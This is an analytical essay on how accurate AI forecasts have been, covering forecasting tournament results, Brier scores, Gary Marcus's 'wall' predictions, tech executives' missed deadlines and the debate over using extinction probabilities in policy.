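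Forecasters in the survey also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three answers are too few to judge anyone's skill, and they depended on one company's classifications. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI abolished the category before the deadline.

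### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts made before ChatGPT did much worse. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

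Four of them concerned AI's abilities. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
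| Its score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, superforecasters more so. But both were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

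Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, someone who overrides a trend in AI should have a specific reason, since experienced forecasters have done so and been less accurate than the trend.

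The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accuracy over one to three years is therefore a poor basis for choosing between views about what happens after that.

### A quiz that shows overconfidence before the answers arrive

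Carlini wanted people to commit to predictions before they knew the outcome. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he complained that confident people say things like "AIs can never reason" but avoid claims that events could refute, such as that AI will never beat a person at Go. He posted roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email respondents their own predictions every January until 2030.

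A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value nine times out of ten. Nobody could check this in early 2025, but Carlini still found evidence of overconfidence. For one question, respondents gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the share of human contestants that the best AI would beat in a programming competition. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. At least half of the respondents were therefore certain to be wrong, even though they could have answered "between 0% and 100%".

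Missing a single question like this could be bad luck, since even a careful forecaster misses one range in ten. But Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) reports the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected human-level AI soon and among people who dismissed language models as a fad. His respondents were readers of his website, not a representative sample. Their ranges were too narrow, which matters a great deal for unknown limits because a narrow range leaves no room for a surprise in either direction.

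### What became of the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has warned for longer than almost anyone that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could hit a wall. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, he wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". His best-known article on the subject, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), argued that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, and that larger models were already starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

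| Claim by Marcus | What happened | Can it be judged? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: deep learning may be approaching a wall | Language models improved enormously | No date or test |
| 2022: scaling may already be reaching its limits | AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics, but models still make things up | Only for particular abilities |
| 2022: pure scaling will eventually run out | Gains from larger pre-training runs shrank in late 2024 | Broadly right, but "eventually" sets no deadline |
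| Start of 2025: no artificial general intelligence that year | None appeared | Right |
| Start of 2025: 2025 "could well be" the year AI valuations start to fall | OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion | Wrong, though hedged |
| February 2025: a major correction, "possibly soon" | In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public at trillion-dollar valuations | No deadline |

Marcus deserves credit for predicting that gains from pre-training would shrink. Much of the field ridiculed him in 2022, and he recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that even Microsoft's chief executive was repeating some of his points by the end of 2024. But he had not said when this would happen or what would follow. An investor who read "hitting a wall" in 2022 as a forecast for AI as a whole would have missed four years of rapid progress.

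The meaning of the claim has also narrowed. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. That version is compatible with any amount of progress short of general intelligence, so neither GPT-4 nor reasoning models could count against it.

Marcus's later predictions are easier to check. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* sorts them into high, medium and low confidence. One was that no system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. An independent grader, Jessica Taylor, agreed that none did. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

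That is a good result, but many of the 17 predicted that things would stay as they were. For example, he predicted that the United States would still regulate AI very little, that few radiologists would lose their jobs to it, and that made-up answers would "continue to haunt" it. In the 2022 tournament, too, a forecast of no change beat most individuals. Marcus also said "high confidence" instead of giving a probability, so we can't tell whether 16 out of 17 makes him well calibrated or too cautious. His one clear failure was about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

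His opponents were just as vague. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Developers have since relied on new training methods as well as scale, but he could reply that those methods also need scale. Yann LeCun mocked the idea of a wall that year but now expects language models to hit one.

### Developers' own deadlines

Company leaders do sometimes give dates, and several have passed:

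- In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. It wasn't, although AI was already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He then predicted superintelligence in 2025 or, failing that, "next year for sure".
- In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judges this false in any sense that matters, since counting lines of code says little about who does the work.
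- Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, announced an imminent "digital labor revolution" led by AI agents. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes one agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

A prediction with a date can still be hard to score. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within two or three years a model "could" seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. In *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Marcus treats this as a failed forecast of general intelligence. But Amodei had described a conversation, which today's models handle well, and "could" means it might not happen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Marcus answered in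 2022 that it hadn't replaced a single one, which is a different test, because a hospital may keep its radiologists even if a program reads scans better.

Leaders have been least reliable about jobs. Altman warned in 2025 that whole categories of work could vanish. A year later, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. He could admit this because he had expected a visible change by a rough date.

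Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades a wider collection of public statements about 2025 and finds that most were too optimistic about AI. Todd found the opposite, mainly because he included surveys as well as volunteered predictions. Surveys collect answers from everyone on a panel, but, as Taylor points out, people who expect an uneventful year seldom announce it. Her own prediction was too pessimistic. She expected that even if AI solved a word puzzle she had set, it would probably still fail a similar one that people find easy.

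### Dates without odds

Dates and tests can expose an error even when the forecaster gives no probability. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" described one possible future year by year. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims:

| Year described | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
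| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the scenario's claims were fully right, which is impressive given that it was written before ChatGPT. The share fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third, so even a forecaster who was broadly right about the direction of AI lost accuracy quickly.

In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner expected human-level AI by 2027. His predictions have a mixed record so far. A mid-2026 scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade away. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, so the grader can't quietly adjust the standard later.

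Dates alone don't show how confident a forecaster was, so Kokotajlo's readers can't tell which of his mistakes should have surprised him. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) addresses this simply, by giving probabilities. It covers five areas, such as video games and mathematics, and names two tasks in each, one that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. The forecasts were too cautious if AI manages all ten tasks and too bold if it manages none. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage about five and would expect an average Brier score of 0.16.

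### Many forecasts, one outcome

The tournament's AI questions suggest that experts understood AI better than superforecasters did, but the evidence may be weak. Experts gave the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on the same improvement in language models. If they are counted as one outcome, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

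The same applies to most of Todd's comparisons. Mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rose because the same few companies' models got better. A forecaster would look good or bad on every question depending on whether they guessed right about that one development. If progress stalled next year, the results would reverse just as widely, and many of today's forecasts for 2030 would all prove too fast.

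Optimists about scaling have been right so far, which is weak evidence in their favour. AI progress has not stalled in the two years since Altman's post, which favours someone who gave a 95% chance of no stall each year over someone who gave 70% by about 1.8 to 1. But this is not evidence for or against a later limit. Someone who expects AI to stall in 2029 and someone who expects no stall can give identical forecasts for 2027 and 2028, and their scores will stay equal until the 2029 outcome is known.

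For the same reason, the data-exhaustion forecasts were more useful than a bare warning that data would run out. Their dates moved as researchers learned more, and because each version named a quantity and a period, its authors could see what had changed. Since 2022, pessimists who sensed a limit have been unable to say where it was, but their record doesn't show that no limit exists.

### Should governments use such probabilities?

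In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for this risk. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar cases, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. Physicists can calculate some risks from a theory, but there is no such theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, but nobody can show that a forecaster who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting human extinction.

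Scoring can't settle which forecasts of very rare events are more accurate. If one forecaster puts a risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, each time the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 1.009 to 1. It would take about 250 independent cases without the event to reach odds of ten to one, yet a tenfold difference in the risk could greatly change how much a government should spend on preventing it. The tournament's finding that short-term accuracy is unrelated to views on long-term risk also supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

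Their argument is weaker for a stall in AI progress. Other technologies provide an imperfect reference class, and the disagreement is over yearly risks like 5% and 30%, which a decade of evidence could tell apart. But a stall is lasting by definition, so forecasters may need several years to agree that one has begun.

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to state probabilities still disagree about them, only less clearly. If one official thinks a stall by 2030 is 10% likely and another thinks it is 60% likely, but neither says so, they may argue for hours about data centre subsidies without finding out why they disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". LEAP tries to improve on this by collecting forecasts every month from 339 experts. Narayanan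 co-authored the paper without contradicting himself, since LEAP asks largely about abilities and adoption over the next few years, where forecasters will soon learn whether they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had misread one question, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later describe AI progress, but the institute had presented their answers as the probability of that progress.

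Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few forecasts have resolved so far to show whose probabilities about advanced AI are trustworthy. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, whereas if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 and leave the two groups almost as hard to tell apart as they were in 2022.
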